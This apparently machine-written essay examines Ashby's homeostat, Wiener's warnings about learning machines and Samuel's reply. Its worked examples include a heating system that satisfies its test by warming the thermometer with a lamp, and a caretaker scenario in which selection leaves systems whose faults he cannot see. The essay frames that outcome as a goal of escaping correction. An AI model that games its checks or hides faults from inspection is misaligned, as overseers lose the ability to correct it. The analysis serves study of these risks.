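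Another difficulty is that some systems never settle. Ashby claims in the summary of the 1960 edition that all isolated state-determined systems go towards equilibrium, but a pendulum without friction swings for ever. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, notes that some chaotic systems that conserve energy wander through nearly all the states open to them. He suggests replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor", a state or set of states that a system approaches from nearby starting points and then does not leave.

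This would cover cycles, including the ones Wiener expected in DAMS, but not the frictionless pendulum or Shalizi's chaotic systems, because those have no attractors. The homeostat does not need a universal law. Friction damps its swings, and when that is not enough, its uniselectors search for a new setting. It only needs a workable setting to exist and the search to find it in time.

The most serious objection is that Ashby chose the homeostat's limits, so he set its goal and the machine found only the means of reaching it. Ashby had a similar worry while building it. In December 1947 he wrote that an "intelligent" machine must adjust more parameters than its design specifies, and that it was not clear whether his machine passed this test.

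Ashby's answer for animals, natural selection, works for a cat, but the homeostat's limits were still his own.

Part of Wiener's stronger claim still holds: a designer may specify only what a machine must avoid and leave it to find something to seek. Battle's robot came to circle its lamp although nobody had told it to, but it often just spun on the spot. Avoiding breakdown sometimes leads a machine to something that looks like a goal, but on this evidence "the overwhelming majority of cases" is much too strong.

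### Learning as a change of policy

Wiener gives his own account of learning in *Progress and Entropy*, a few pages before he praises Ashby's. He defines feedback as the ability to adjust future conduct by past performance. Simple feedback corrects a single movement. In a higher form, past experience changes "whole policies of behavior", which can look like a conditioned reflex or like learning. For example, a gunner who sees a shell pass behind an aeroplane may aim further ahead with the next one. If shells keep passing behind fast aeroplanes, the gunner may change policy by adopting a new rule for aiming at all of them.

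The homeostat's second loop fits this description, with the connections as the policy. But Wiener also wanted a learning machine to record whether it had performed its task, store that information in something like a memory, and use it to determine what it does next. The homeostat uses only the fact that its present setting has failed, and does not store it. An engineer could add a memory of failed settings without giving up any part of Ashby's theory, so the two accounts are compatible on this point.

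Wiener's and Ashby's accounts also complement each other. Wiener's feedback needs a reference state, and Ashby's selection can explain how an animal came to have one without a designer. Ashby, in turn, admitted that his stable systems usually need feedback to pursue a goal strongly.

The 1943 paper's account of purpose differs from Ashby's in the case of the torpedo. The torpedo is the paper's clearest example of a purposeful machine, and it destroys itself by succeeding. Ashby could describe it as keeping the error in its course within limits, but doing so is not essential to the torpedo's survival. He had noticed something similar in animals, writing in August 1941 that brain activity will sometimes conduct an animal, "with great ingenuity, to its death", and that survival is only a by-product.

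## Could such a machine pursue ends its makers did not want?

A machine, like the animal in Ashby's note, can go wrong while every part of it works. An ultrastable machine changes its connections until the chosen variables stay within their limits, then stops changing them, whatever else the new connections do. In May 1942 Ashby had counted this indifference in his theory's favour, since any arrangement with the right equilibrium will do. But the machine may therefore settle on an arrangement its makers would have rejected if they had thought of it.

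### Warming the thermometer

Suppose a heating system works on Ashby's principle. The variable it has to keep within limits is the reading of a thermometer on the wall, which must stay between 19 and 21 °C. The system controls a radiator and also, through an oversight, a small lamp next to the thermometer. It is 5 °C outside. At full power the radiator makes the room 15 degrees warmer. The lamp at full power makes the thermometer 15 degrees warmer than the room and hardly affects the room itself. If the radiator runs at a fraction r of its full power and the lamp at a fraction s, then:

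room temperature = 5 + 15r
thermometer reading = 5 + 15r + 15s

Whenever the reading is outside its limits, the system picks new values of r and s at random. With the radiator on full and the lamp off, the room and the thermometer are both at 20 °C. With the radiator off and the lamp on full, the thermometer is still at 20 °C but the room is at 5 °C. The search can stop at either setting or at many mixtures of the two. If all values of r and s are equally likely, only about one acceptable setting in nineteen brings the room up to 19 °C.

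The test that identified the torpedo's goal also shows that this system regulates the thermometer's reading rather than the room's temperature. The system starts to search if the owner holds ice against the thermometer in a warm room, but does nothing if he opens a window and keeps the thermometer warm by hand.

The owner could put a second thermometer on the opposite wall and require both readings to stay within limits. That rules out every bad setting in this example, but he would only think of it once he knew about the lamp. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener made a similar point about "failsafe" devices, which make a failure take a harmless form, as when a broken pump empties itself instead of exploding. He thought they were useful against dangers that engineers already understand, but of very little use against those nobody has recognised.

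Ashby's training experiment had the same kind of gap. He punished the homeostat by forcing a magnet past its limit, and the machine would have stopped searching at any setting that ended the punishment. It could end the punishment only by changing its response, because it had no way to act on Ashby's hand. If it had been able to block his hand, that would also have ended the search.

### Playing better than the designer

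The owner of the heating system can understand the trick once he finds the lamp. He might not understand it if the machine were cleverer than he was, and Ashby thought a machine could be. In the first published account of the homeostat, in *Electronic Engineering* in December 1948, he speculated that a perfected version might play chess with "a subtlety and depth of strategy" beyond its designer's.

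Ashby argued in "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" that a machine can produce something its designer did not put in. The designer can supply a source of random variation and a rule for keeping whatever wins, instead of a good strategy. Some of the variations will be strategies he would never have thought of, and he only has to be able to recognise a win, which is much easier than playing well. Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, lists the paper under 1952, together with a short contribution on the mechanical chess player to that year's Macy conference.

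This is right in principle, but it doesn't account for how long the machine would take. If a strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, there are about a million possible strategies. It takes roughly 400 games to tell a strategy that wins 55% of the time from one that wins 50%, so trying them all would take about 400 million games, or some 800 years at one game a minute. Such a slow search supports the complaint at the Macy conference that random resetting is not learning.

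Arthur Samuel of IBM avoided the problem with a checkers program that used the results of past games to decide what to change. Wiener describes this kind of program as scoring each legal move by a weighted sum of several features. Suppose one move rates 5 for command of the board, 2 for mobility and 1 for pieces, and another rates 4, 4 and 2. With weights of 10, 3 and 2, the program chooses the first move by 58 to 56. If it changes the weights to 9, 4 and 4 because of its record of won and lost games, it chooses the second by 60 to 57.

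In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that after 10 to 20 hours of training, checkers programs were clearly better than the people who had programmed them. He concluded that they "most definitely escape" from their makers' completely effective control. Four years later he was more careful, noting that Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, had been no expert at the game and had gone back to beating the program after some instruction and practice.

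Even when it was winning, the program surpassed Samuel only in its choice of means. It adjusted its own weights, but Samuel had defined what counted as a win. A person also sets the goal for the machine in Ashby's "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956). Ashby argued that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right answer from many possible ones, and that a machine can amplify a person's power of selection much as an engine amplifies muscle. The person still has to provide the test for a right answer. If that test is a thermometer reading, a better amplifier will only discover sooner that it can pass by warming the thermometer with a lamp.

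### Wiener's warnings

Wiener was worried about learning machines before Samuel's program was well known. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he distinguished a machine's constraints, which learning cannot alter, from its preferences, which learning can alter. He wrote that if the designer of a chess machine fails to build in the rules of chess as constraints, learning may turn the machine "without notice" into one that does something else entirely.

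At that time Wiener still thought the main danger came from people. Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed *Cybernetics* for *Le Monde* in 1948, had imagined a machine that would govern a state. Wiener replied that such a machine was much too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but that a small group might use it to control everyone else.

The chapter ends with two stories about magic. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a father uses the paw to wish for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener compared the paw to a machine that cannot learn and so carries out its instructions literally. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a bottle and lets out an angry djinnee. Wiener compared the djinnee to a machine that can learn, which "will in no way be obliged" to make the decisions we would have made.

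By 1964 Wiener had given up this contrast and expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. The heating system suggests he was right, because it learns in Ashby's modest sense, but only to meet a literal test.

None of these warnings refers to Ashby. Wiener mentions "the homeostats of Dr. Ashby" a few pages before the monkey's paw, and elsewhere in the book calls Ashby's work probably the greatest modern contribution on the analogies between organisms and machines. But he does not connect that work with the danger. The 1960 article and *God and Golem, Inc.* do not mention Ashby.

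The 1960 article, which began as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, is mostly about speed. Wiener granted that people may be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps not until long after it has finished its task. In his example, a factory programmed for maximum productivity makes bottles nobody will buy, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it.

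Speed matters because the faster the factory runs, the less time its owner has to notice a problem. If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 8,000, it has 360,000 unsold bottles after six months. If it makes 100,000 a day and sales stay the same, it has that many in under four days, perhaps before the owner has seen a sales report.

An off switch does not help if a factory's owner doesn't know that he should use it. Wiener compared such an owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because they send back no information about his position. If we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, we need to be certain beforehand that we have given it the purpose we actually want and not just something that resembles it.

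The case that worried Wiener most was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival.

Wiener also argued by analogy with slavery. A master wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. This argument is less convincing, because a slave has wishes of his own that conflict with his master's, and Wiener gives no reason why a machine should have wishes of its own.

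### Samuel's reply

Samuel attacked this weak point in *Science* that September, in a short piece subtitled "A Refutation". He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by the programmer's rules. A program might revise those rules, but only if someone had specified how.

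Ashby would have agreed with part of this. According to the introduction to a reprint of his 1962 paper *Principles of the self-organizing system*, one of his aims was to reject the idea that a machine can change its own organisation by itself. The homeostat supports his view, because although its uniselectors change the connections between the magnets, the machine as a whole follows the same rules throughout.

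Samuel's reply counters the idea of a rebellious machine, but it does not refute most of Wiener's examples. The bottle factory could ruin its owner without having a will of its own. Warming the thermometer is what Samuel called a subsidiary intention, since it follows from the owner's rule and the wiring he installed, even though he did not know he had put it in. Returning to the question in 1964, Wiener conceded that in one sense the designer had built in all of the checkers program's unexpected intelligence. But he pointed out that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, Samuel should have had no trouble beating it.

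### Keeping a person in the loop

Wiener thought people usually avoid the consequences of bad wishes by checking their progress and turning back before it is too late. They lose that chance with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

Wiener's fullest example is machine translation. One test is to have one machine translate an English text into Danish and another translate it back, then compare the result with the original. He called this a necessary test but perhaps not a sufficient one. Two machines that passed the English through unchanged, for example, would get a perfect score. He recommended that an expert translator act as critic and teach the machine by exercises, and he wanted people to take part in medical diagnosis too.

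A critic can also notice when the test itself is out of date. Wiener wrote that the basis of homeostasis, "whether for the individual or the race", must sooner or later be reconsidered. He was thinking mainly of societies that cling to old economic doctrines, but his point applies to any machine with fixed limits. For example, a temperature range of 19 to 21 °C may suit one tenant but be dangerous for the next.

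### Misstated goals and emergent goals

In all these examples, the trouble starts when somebody specifies a reading, a number of bottles or a score as the goal but wants something else. A goal can also emerge without anyone specifying it, from whatever determines which arrangements last. Wiener came close to this idea in 1954, when he wrote that machines designed to avoid breakdown will look for purposes. The two dangers are easy to confuse because both can appear in the same machine.

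Suppose a caretaker looks after many heating systems of the kind described above. Of every 100 settings that give the required thermometer reading, say 5 warm the room and 95 rely on a lamp. In 85 of those 95, the caretaker can see the lamp, and he makes the system search again. In the other 10, the lamp is behind a panel. Eventually every system is in one of the 15 settings he leaves alone, and two thirds of the systems rely on a hidden lamp.

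Nobody specified hidden lamps, and no part of the system contains information about the caretaker. But if he starts to look behind the panels, the systems he catches will search until they reach settings that he again leaves alone. The best reason to say the homeostat had a purpose was that it reached the same end by different means, and by that standard these systems have the goal of escaping correction. Better inspection does help, because five systems in six will warm the room if he can detect all but one of the bad settings.

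An owner can correct a misstated goal by choosing a better test, such as the second thermometer. But to find an emergent goal, he has to consider everything that can end an arrangement, including his own attempts to correct it.

The homeostat gives little reason to expect machines to develop survival as a goal, the emergent goal that people fear most. The introduction to *Principles of the self-organizing system* compares the random resets to mutations and claims that a homeostat whose new setting failed "expired", but the machine just moved its switches again. This process selects settings, and one that slowly wore out the machine would pass the test for as long as the magnets stayed near the centre. This fits Ashby's view that survival is only a by-product of what the brain does. But if the makers copied the machines that lasted longest and scrapped the rest, anything that helped a machine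 to last would tend to spread.
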